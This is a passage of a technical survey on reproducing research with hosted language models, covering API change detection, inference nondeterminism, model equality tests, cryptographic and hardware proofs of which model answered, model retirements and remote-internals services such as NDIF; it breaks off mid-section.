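In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. To detect changes in the rest, they look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. Even with the randomness set to zero, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time. They monitored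 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The host's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Neither method can show what caused a change, which may not involve the weights. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ (2025) reports that the bugs were in infrastructure, request routing and code compilation. At the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went undetected for weeks. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that one of them also affected Claude Opus 3, an older model. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic as saying that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Even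 if a provider keeps that promise and preserves the weights, a bug can make a rerun of an experiment unreliable.

### Why the same weights give different answers

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example in which a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and small differences in the totals can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, so that two runs of the same prompt produce different text from that token on.

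The order of addition varies mainly because servers process many users' requests together in batches. The software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. An identical batch would give an identical result, but a user can't control what other people send.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. It set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the software always chose the most likely token. It then sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that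 the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. The fix also works only while the chip and the software version stay the same. This kind of noise will often matter little for an average over many questions, but it matters more in a study that quotes individual answers or traces how one came about.

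Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, changes the calculation more, and so do hidden instructions, even trivial ones. *Dating the Model* (2026) changed only the date in the hidden system prompt, in a setup with no randomness. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, differed between the best and worst dates in 2024 by 3.5 points on MMLU and by 6.1 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

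*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) compared pairs of plausible dates across several models and benchmarks. Accuracy differed by a median of 2.3 points between two dates. For the most different pair, a median of 12.0% of individual results flipped and accuracy differed by 6.2 points. A new date alone could therefore cause the five-point fall in the example above. Someone running downloaded weights can set the date back, but the user of a hosted model may not know that a date is present.

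Filters can also alter or block an answer. Michaelov and colleagues add that no closed API they examined offers fully deterministic output, so answers will vary somewhat even when a user fixes every available setting.

### Testing an endpoint against published weights

Detecting a change is easier than establishing which model is answering. The standard method for the second task comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. It needs only text from the endpoint, plus a copy of the weights that the tester trusts. The test works as follows:

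1. Choose a set of prompts. The main set had 25 snippets from Wikipedia in five languages, each with a request to continue the paragraph.
2. Run the trusted weights and collect about ten continuations per prompt.
3. Collect the same number from the endpoint, with the same settings.
4. Compare continuations of the same prompt in pairs, and score each pair by the number of positions at which the two texts match.
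5. Calculate the distance between the two sources: the average score within the reference sample, plus the average within the endpoint's sample, minus twice the average between the two.
6. Draw pairs of samples from the trusted weights alone, many times, and calculate the same distance. If the endpoint's distance is larger than nearly all of these, reject the claim that it serves the same model.

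An example with one-word answers and invented numbers shows why step 5 works. Suppose the trusted model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the endpoint answers "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. Two answers from the trusted model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from the endpoint match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One answer from each matches with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The distance is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. The distance would be zero if the two sources had the same probabilities.

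In simulations with ten continuations per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text. It was much weaker at telling 32-bit from 16-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, accepting either precision as genuine, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

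| Host | Llama endpoints tested | Different from Meta's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| DeepInfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together AI | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

By this measure, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that could alter the output. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, that he did the work in his Stanford role, and that no host saw the results before publication.

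A host's clean result in one year is a poor guide to the next. DeepInfra passed every test in 2024. In November 2025, Leshin, Shah and colleagues monitored several hosts of Kimi-K2-0905, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot (*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, 2026). Each check sent 800 short requests and compared the answers with earlier ones. The checks detected a change in DeepInfra's endpoint nearly every time, but never in Moonshot's own. In December they detected a change at a third host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A team trying to replicate a paper that used Kimi-K2-0905 therefore needs to know which host served the model, as well as the model's name.

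*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the equality test on smaller models that a host had secretly quantized. The test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about its false-alarm rate on an honest host. This is hard to reconcile with the median of 77.4%. The same paper found large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable host, and attributed them to different software for running it. A pass is therefore weak evidence that an endpoint serves the stated model, and although a failure is better evidence of a difference, that difference may be harmless. In Gao and colleagues' comparison of distances with accuracy on a coding test, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps.

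Later tests try to learn more from each answer. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that takes a single answer per prompt from the endpoint and ranks it among about 100 from a local copy. If the endpoint and the local copy are the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. DiFR's own method runs a trusted copy with the same random seed as the endpoint, so the two should choose nearly the same tokens. That requires some cooperation from the host, and *Agents of Discovery* notes that OpenAI's API does not let users set a seed. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the distance measure to AI agents, comparing which tools they choose in a fixed set of situations.

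All these identity tests need a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can produce one by running the model themselves. Having to run a very large model partly defeats the purpose of using a host, though a team could rent machines for a day and save reference answers for later checks. With a closed model, outsiders can at best save its answers now and compare them with later ones. That can reveal a change after the first sample, but it can't show that the first sample came from the model the company named.

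A dishonest host could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky for the host, because the inconsistency could be discovered elsewhere. Ruling out this tactic for a closed model would require a cryptographic proof or other evidence from the provider.

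## Proving which model answered without releasing it

Cryptographers have been working on ways for a provider to send evidence of which model produced each answer while keeping the model's weights private. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons to want this. A routing service may secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker may tamper with the text on its way to the user. Users can't reliably detect either from the quality of an answer.

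The method has three steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint calculated from all the weights. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights that matches it.
2. The provider runs the researcher's prompt and returns the reply.
3. The provider also returns evidence that the committed weights produced that reply. The researcher checks the evidence against the commitment without seeing the weights.

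Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the committed weights, x is the prompt, r is the seed that fixes any random choices, y is the reply, and F is the exact procedure, including how it rounds numbers. The evidence can be a mathematical proof or a signature from a secure chip.

### How checking can cost less than computing

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a checker can test a product without redoing the multiplication. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying A by B gives C, where

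A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

and a semicolon separates the rows. The last entry of C should be 50. The checker picks a random column of numbers, say v = (2, 3), and compares A(Bv) with Cv:

- Bv = (28, 38), so A(Bv) = (104, 236)
- Cv = (104, 239)

A mismatch shows that the product is wrong. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 75 million multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes 125 billion. The check can miss an error for some choices of v, but this is very unlikely if the checker draws v's entries from a large enough range.

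Solberg's system, Sable, uses a related but more elaborate check called sumcheck. It reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about single values at a random point, and the commitment lets the checker verify those values without holding the matrices. The proof repeats this for every layer, working backwards from the reply to the prompt. Lookup tables handle steps that aren't multiplications. The random choices come from a hash of what the provider has already sent, so the provider can't prepare false values to suit them.

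Sable's proofs reveal information about the weights beyond the fact that the claim is true, which means they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that someone who collected about 19,000 of them could reconstruct every weight, so the system suits only open-weight models for now.

### FlashProve

Anthropic built FlashProve, a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and released the code in November 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Most of the figures below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The times for single and batched requests come from 孙 (2026), *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese account of the technical report.

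| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) |
| Length of the request, including the reply | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Time to prove on one graphics chip | 58 seconds for one request, 223 seconds for 24 together | 92.5 seconds for one request |
| Cost relative to running the model | 72 times the chip time, 94 at the heaviest load tested | 41 to 50 times as long |
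| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check one proof | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two cost ratios use different chips and different software as their baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient.

Earlier systems were much slower. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than running a model normally. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, although that test ran on a different, much smaller machine.

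An overhead of 72 times would be hard to justify for every customer's request, but a scientific study needs far fewer proofs. At FlashProve's batch speed, one H100 chip would take about 2.6 hours to produce the proofs for a test of 1,000 short questions. The proofs would fill about 19 GB, and an ordinary computer could check them one after another in under six hours. The provider would also need about 39 minutes to prepare the commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests. FlashProve cannot yet handle long conversations or agents because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request.

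Anthropic's team wrote computer-checked proofs that the protocol rejects false claims, accepts true ones and hides the weights. The proofs apply to the team's formal version of the protocol. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that this version, the paper and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

### Which version of the model the proof describes

Rounding makes a server's totals depend on the order of addition, so a provider can't prove an exact result without first fixing how every step rounds. FlashProve and Sable both convert the model to a version that uses only whole numbers. Sums of whole numbers are the same in any order, so this version always gives the same reply to the same prompt and seed, however busy the server is. That would remove the variation that Thinking Machines measured.

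The conversion also changes the model. In Solberg's test on Wikipedia text, the converted Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Average scores changed less, with two newer Qwen models losing no more than 1.7 points on two standard benchmarks after Solberg converted them. Unless the provider serves the converted version to ordinary customers, a researcher gets proofs about a model that is similar but not identical to the one those customers use.

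Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers this a basic flaw, because an honest provider whose server and converted model disagree can't produce a proof at all. Song, an independent researcher, leaves the server's arithmetic alone and records intermediate results as it runs. A later proof covers a random sample of the computation and allows for rounding error. If at least half of the work is bad, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is

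(1/2)¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻¹⁰⁵

With the default settings, a provider that skipped at least half of the computation would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing, even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. But Song acknowledges that a provider could skip just under half in every reply and still pass. Lowering this threshold to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The full demonstration so far uses a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and one proof took 450 seconds of GPU time. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also accept weaker certainty in return for a proof that takes less computation.

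### Hidden prompts, filters and the choice of reply

Proof systems differ in whether they cover hidden instructions. Sable requires the researcher to have the complete input, including any system prompt. If the provider secretly adds text before the question, the proof is for a different input and the check fails. FlashProve's checker also uses the input and the output. A researcher could therefore rule out a hidden date or instruction as the cause of a result, which addresses part of what Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem.

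Commercial providers may not want to reveal their system prompts. Song's design includes the hidden prompt in the commitment, so a researcher can confirm without reading the prompt that the provider used the committed one. That is enough for a rerun under the same conditions, but it doesn't show how much the prompt contributed to the answer.

Song's proof does not cover filters that run as separate models unless the provider commits to them separately. If a filter rewrote a reply, a proof of the model's own output would fail because the text would no longer match. A filter that blocks replies is harder to deal with, because the proofs for the remaining replies are all valid even though the sample is skewed. A provider could skew it deliberately by declining to answer awkward questions.

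Random choice of tokens creates a similar problem. FlashProve's default check covers only the most likely first token after the prompt. An optional check covers every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. According to 孙, it adds no measurable proving time. Neither check shows whether the provider picked tokens at random as it should, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as a complete one. A provider could therefore generate several replies and return the most harmless one, which would lower any measured rate of misaligned answers, such as Betley and colleagues', without changing the weights. Sable prevents this by deriving the random seed partly from a number that the researcher supplies, and by proving that the reply ended where the model's rules required.

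### Signatures from secure hardware

Some processors and graphics chips can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation. If the program also hashes the weights as it loads them and includes that hash in the attestation, a researcher can compare the weights' hash with the published commitment.

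An attestation identifies the software and weights that the chip loaded, but the researcher has to trust that the chip ran them correctly. With a zero-knowledge proof, the researcher doesn't have to trust the chip, because the proof shows that the calculation itself was done correctly. Attestation takes far less computation, however. The chip runs the normal model and signs a short message, and the main extra work is encrypting data as it enters and leaves the sealed area.

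The sealed program may also include the system prompt, the filters and the rule for picking tokens, in which case the hash covers them too. But a hash of secret software shows only that the software hasn't changed. To learn what the software does, someone outside the company has to read the code and confirm that it produces the same hash.

An audit could use this arrangement to keep the weights and the test questions private. The developer would load the weights into the sealed area, the auditor would load the questions and scoring code, and the chip would sign a record containing the score and the hashes of the weights, questions and code. Readers could then confirm which model the auditor tested, if they trusted the hardware.

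Song objects that hardware attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to leaks through side channels such as timing. It also ties the researcher to particular chips and, according to Song, leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a guide from the company noze, says hardware attestation is available now but notes that Nvidia's stated protections for the H100 don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a problem when the provider under test owns the machines, because it may have the physical access such an attack requires.

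### Linking a commitment to a named model

A commitment identifies a set of weights but doesn't show that they belong to the named model. For an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and recalculate the commitment. Solberg insists that researchers never take the commitment from the server they are checking. For a closed model, only the developer can calculate it, so someone with access to the weights, such as an embedded evaluator, would have to confirm that it matches the model the developer tested and released. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) add in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof doesn't show that a model with secret weights does as much computation as its advertised size suggests.

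Checking whether a model has changed between two dates is easier. If a paper prints the commitment next to the model's name, a second team can ask for proofs against the same commitment a year later. If the proofs pass, the weights are the same, whatever name the provider now uses. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that proving which version is running appears feasible with current methods, and would be useful to auditors checking whether their results still apply to the model in service.

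### What this adds to the four requirements

Proofs and attestations help most when researchers need a model that stays fixed. If OpenAI had published a commitment and attached a proof or an attestation to each answer, Tschisgale and Wulff could have tested their guess about compressed copies of GPT-4o. Anyone who keeps the commitment, prompt, reply and cryptographic proof can check them years after the model is shut down, so verifying an alarming answer no longer requires trusting whoever saved the transcript. An attestation can do the same as long as people trust the manufacturer's keys.

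Neither method lets a second team run new queries after the provider has retired the model. OpenAI could publish a cryptographic commitment to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and still retire the model as planned. The provider also has to cooperate while the model is running, since only someone with the weights can produce a proof. Researchers can check a proof on an ordinary computer without contacting the company, and can pass it to colleagues to check the same way. A contract can still forbid them to publish what they find.

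Zero-knowledge proofs hide a model's activations by design, and Song's system also withholds the scores for possible next tokens. In principle, a provider could disclose a chosen activation and prove that the committed weights produced it, which would let researchers check the activations that a remote service provides from a closed model. Gradients would need a further proof, because computing them means working backwards through the model. Fine-tuning that changes the committed weights would require a new commitment. FlashProve and FlashProve-Next prove only replies, so researchers still depend on the developer for a closed model's activations.

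## Repeating studies after a hosted model has changed or gone

A proof can show that a saved answer came from a model that has since been shut down, but rerunning a study requires the model itself. Attempts to rerun published studies that used commercial models have often failed, partly because of the models and partly for other reasons.

### An audit of software-engineering papers

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to repeat work from two leading software-engineering conferences of 2024. They searched the 425 papers of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) for terms such as "LLM" and "GPT" and kept the 78 that reported experiments with language models. Few of these came with usable code, so they added seven papers from a second conference, choosing only those with a badge from the Association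 for Computing Machinery (ACM) for sharing their materials. Of the resulting 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI's models.

Of those 69, only 18 seemed to provide complete, working code and data, and 13 of the 18 proved unusable when checked more closely. The team reran the other five, up to 30 times each or until it had spent about $500, but could not fully reproduce any of them. It chose not to ask the original researchers for help, which might have fixed some of the failures.

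| Study | Task | Original figures that returned | What else may have differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Translating code between languages | Neither of 2 | GPT-4 version not recorded; tools for running the code rebuilt |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Summarising code | None | Main model withdrawn; GPT-3.5 version not recorded; instructions missing |
| Siddiq and colleagues | Writing search patterns for text | 5 of 26 | Later GPT-3.5 version used; scoring code rebuilt |
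| Zhou and colleagues | Finding security flaws in code | About two-thirds | GPT-3.5 version not recorded; faulty code repaired |
| Xiao and colleagues | Sorting computer logs | 25 of 32 | One measure missing from the code |

Most of the papers that dropped out did so for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. Thirty-five of the 85 had no code or data available, and 15 more had materials too incomplete to recover. Eight identified their model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Of the 13 papers that failed on closer inspection, the audit lists no problem with a withdrawn model for ten. Their faults included missing scripts and reliance on other software whose version was not recorded. The remaining three used withdrawn models, but each also had at least one other fault. The team repaired similar faults in other papers, so the missing model may still have been the decisive obstacle for some of these three.

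Retirement also affected two of the five studies that the team could rerun. In one of them, Ahmed and colleagues had tested whether adding facts about a program to the prompt helps a model summarise the program. They did most of their experiments, including those that measured each addition separately, on code-davinci-002, which OpenAI has withdrawn. Angermeir and colleagues could repeat only a comparison on GPT-3.5. The richer prompt still did slightly better than the simpler one for Java, but it now did worse for Python and PHP, so the rerun supports different advice from the original.

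Sampling noise explains little of this. Angermeir and colleagues compared each original figure with the range that covered the middle 95% of their reruns. Of the 26 figures from Siddiq and colleagues, 21 fell outside their ranges. If nothing had changed, about one in 20 would have, which is one or two of the 26. Pan and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but the average in 15 reruns never exceeded 56%. Chance can't produce a gap that large, but the audit can't show how much of it comes from a different GPT-4 version and how much from the rebuilt tools.

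Noise can also make a result look more reproducible than it is. In one setup from Zhou and colleagues, precision (the share of the model's alarms that were correct) ranged from 50% to 82% across 30 reruns. The original 75.2% fell inside that range, but the range is so wide that almost any plausible figure would have.

Xiao and colleagues had used a fixed, dated version of their model, and more of their figures were reproduced than in any other study. This is expected, but five studies are far too few to establish a pattern, and Angermeir and colleagues found none.

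At least four of the five reruns used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 or gpt-4-0613. The team presented the audit at ICSE 2026, which ended on 18 April. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a notice, dated 22 April, that both versions would be shut down on 23 October. A third team that doubted the audit would now be unable to run those models.

### Labels for political texts

Political scientists use language models to label large numbers of texts, then analyze the labels statistically. In 2024, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling examined how well such work replicates. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) describes their study and disputes part of its interpretation.

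Barrie and colleagues gave the same labelling tasks to the same models over several months. Separately, they repeated a task many times and averaged the output. Results varied substantially in both exercises, enough to change later estimates and their statistical significance. Repeating a task many times shows how noisy the model is, while reruns months apart also reflect any changes the provider made in between. Only variation across months that exceeds the noise is evidence that the hosted model changed.

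The researchers also compared the models with crowd workers who labelled texts in repeated rounds. The hosted models varied more from run to run than the people did, but a copy of Llama run locally varied less. This suggests that hosting contributes to the variation, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because Llama is also a different model. A cleaner test would run one open-weight model both locally and through a host.

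Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison set several different models against a single pool of human workers, which would naturally vary less. Nobody knows whether people would look as consistent if a new group of research assistants did the labelling each month.

They also propose judging a rerun by whether it recovers the same distribution of results, rather than identical output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model labels texts with 80% accuracy in the original study and 77% in the rerun, and that accuracy across repeated runs of either has a standard deviation of one percentage point.

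- With one run each, the difference has a standard deviation of 1 × √2 ≈ 1.4 points. A gap of three points is about 2.1 times that, which chance would produce roughly once in 30 comparisons.
- With 20 runs each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 1 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.32 points. The same gap is now more than nine times the standard error, and chance is no longer a serious explanation.

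A second team can do this calculation only if the first team recorded the spread of its results. Once the provider retires the model, nobody outside the company can measure that spread.

Comparing accuracy alone can miss changes that affect a study's findings. Two sets of runs may be equally accurate but mislabel different texts, and a few changed labels on influential cases can shift the final estimate. Across three datasets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the choice of measurement could reverse the sign of a result. A team that replaces a retired model with its recommended successor could therefore reach the opposite conclusion even if no one made an error.

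Barrie and colleagues recommend open-weight models as the closest available option to exact replication. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) give psychologists similar advice.

### The withdrawal of Codex

The model that Ahmed and colleagues lost, code-davinci-002, belonged to the Codex family. OpenAI introduced Codex in 2021 as a version of GPT-3 trained on public code, and offered it free in a limited test phase. It also became popular for other purposes. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down all four Codex models that Thursday.

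AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* tried to estimate how much research was affected. Its search found 96 computer-science preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. The newsletter called this an undercount because it missed work published elsewhere or still in draft. However, some of the 96 may mention Codex without having used it. OpenAI told users to move to GPT-3.5, which AI Snake Oil said was worse in some settings, but even a better model would not have helped researchers reproduce results obtained with Codex.

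Developers also complained. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called the decision a strategic misstep that was shaking people's confidence in OpenAI as a platform to build on. OpenAI defended it by saying that Codex had always been a free, limited test with tight restrictions on use, unlike its widely available models. That is a reasonable answer to a business that built a product on a test version, but a weaker one to readers of the published papers, who did not choose the model.

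After the protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) quotes his explanation: "We didn't realize how much people liked this model". Researchers had to apply through a form, and OpenAI decided whom to admit. AI Snake Oil complained that the company hadn't explained who counted as a researcher, how long approval would take or how many people it would accept. OpenAI offered access only "for a limited period of time" and gave no end date.

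OpenAI did keep at least one of the models running after the planned shutdown. Its *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute interruption on 2 June, ten weeks after that date. In July OpenAI announced that code-davinci-002 would close on 4 January 2024. Researchers therefore had a little over nine extra months, which was enough to finish a project but not to let later readers check it. Ahmed and colleagues presented their paper at ICSE 2024 after the scheduled closure of the model they had used for most of their experiments.

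AI Snake Oil also warned that OpenAI would keep dated versions of its newer models for only three months, but they lasted much longer. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 ran until 26 March 2026, although from January 2024 it was available only to customers who already used it. A team that took up the prime-number dispute in 2025 could therefore have tested that version only through one of those customers' accounts.

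### Retirement and preservation

OpenAI promises six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised versions, such as those for chat or coding. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. But it closes a model to new customers as soon as it announces the retirement, so a team that has never used the model may get no notice if it wants to repeat a study.

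The table shows how long some dated versions lasted, counting from the date in the version's name.

| Version | Shutdown date | Time since version date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23 October 2026 | 40 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 3 (February 2024) | 5 January 2026 | 22 months | 6 months |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (October 2024) | 19 February 2026 | 16 months | 2 months |
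| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | 19 February 2026 | 12 months | Nearly 4 months |

If a hosted model is available for only a year or so, researchers have little time to run a study and get it through review before a second team reads it and starts a rerun. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, all of that would have had to happen within 12 months.

Anthropic's November 2025 promise to preserve weights also covers models that see significant use inside the company. The company admits that retiring models restricts research on them. It describes preservation as a small, low-cost step, but keeping models available is expensive because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Anthropic hopes to make past models available to the public again but has set no date.

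An outside researcher can repeat a study on preserved weights only with the company's permission, software that can load the weights, enough chips to run them and the original system prompt. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights covers Claude Sonnet 3.7, but requests to the model now return an error. OpenAI's retirement policy contains nothing about keeping weights.

Claude Opus 3 is the exception among Anthropic's retired models because people can still apply for API access. Anthropic says it intends to approve requests liberally and encourages anyone who would find the model valuable to apply. The terms are more generous than those Codex users got in 2023, and the access has no announced end date. But Anthropic still decides who may run the model and can stop offering it.

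If Anthropic ever revived another model, a cryptographic commitment published while the original was in service would let researchers confirm that the weights were the same.

### A government order

A provider may also lose the right to serve a model. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Reuters' *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the company was responding to a US directive that cited national security. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.

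The government first relaxed the order for Mythos 5, allowing US organisations it considered trustworthy to use the model again in late June. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed the change.

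The interruption lasted 18 days, which most research projects could wait out, but the conditions for restoring access may matter more. ITPro reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards to end the dispute. An experiment run in early June and repeated in July may therefore have tested different systems under the same model name, especially if the questions involved topics the safeguards block.

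A ban that actually separated users by nationality would have been awkward for universities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that letting foreign staff use a controlled model, even indirectly through an internal tool, could count as an export. By the same reasoning, an American laboratory with foreign students might have had to exclude some of its members from a study. Notice periods offer no protection here, because OpenAI's policy makes an exception for safety and compliance, and Anthropic's 60-day notice period did not apply in practice.

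A company cannot switch off a downloaded copy, but a government could still outlaw using it or sending it to a colleague abroad.

### How long a downloaded copy lasts

Downloaded models can also become unusable. The repository may disappear, the licence may forbid passing copies on, and the software that runs the model may stop working on newer machines. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model, and to keep a copy that they can redistribute if the licence allows. Storage is rarely an obstacle. At two bytes per weight, Llama-3.1-405B takes up about 810 GB, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

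If a model's licence permits downloading but not redistribution and the public repository closes, the original team still has the model but can't legally give it to people who want to check its work. Angermeir and colleagues had a similar problem with code in the software-engineering audit. They built a package that reruns all five studies, but they left out the studies' own files, partly because some researchers might have published theirs without a licence. The package fetches those files from the original repositories each time, so if a repository closes, the part that depends on it will stop working.

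In the same audit, the repository behind one paper with an ACM badge had already expired. Another badge, "Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable", is supposed to certify that materials are complete and that others can run them. About a year after ACM reviewers awarded it, half of the papers that held it did not meet the requirements. Most of the materials the team checked had not changed since the 2024 conferences. Either the reviewers had missed faults, or the software the materials depended on had changed.

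Unrecorded software versions were among the most common faults in the audit, affecting six of the 18 papers that had looked usable. The code that runs an old open-weight model can fail for the same reason. One remedy is a container, which packages a program with the exact versions of everything it needs. Angermeir and colleagues used one for every study they reran. A container can't include the chip, though, and a model may behave slightly differently on new hardware. If a team saves a few hundred reference answers alongside the weights, later researchers can check for such differences with the kind of statistical test that Gao and colleagues developed for hosted models.

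People outside the original team can often repair these problems. The code from Ahmed and colleagues called functions that newer versions of its software libraries no longer supported, and the auditors got it running by installing older versions. They could not install code-davinci-002 themselves because OpenAI had never released its weights.

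## Testing services that open a model's internals remotely

Many teams have no machine large enough to run a model, even when its developer publishes the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs such models for them on a university supercomputer. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free software library from the same group at Northeastern University.

### From the researcher's code to the server and back

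Researchers usually study a model's internals by inserting their own code between its steps, on the machine that runs the model. NNsight separates the experiment from the machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a process with six steps:

1. The researcher loads an outline of the model, which gives the shape of every part but contains no weights. A laptop can hold it.
2. The researcher writes the experiment in PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks, and marks the values to keep with the command `.save()`.
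3. NNsight doesn't run this code immediately. It records each operation in an intervention graph, which sets out what to read from the model, what to calculate and what to change.
4. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, where it joins a queue.
5. The server has already loaded the model. It runs the researcher's prompt and carries out the recorded operations at the right points along the way.
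6. The server returns the saved values and discards everything else.

The same code can run on the researcher's own machine. Adding `remote=True` sends it to NDIF instead, so a team can develop a method on a small local model and then try it on a large remote one.

A model's computation is already a graph, C = (V, A, E), in which V is the set of values, A is the set of operations and E is the set of arrows between them. The experiment adds a second graph with its own values V′ and operations A′. Two kinds of arrow join the graphs:

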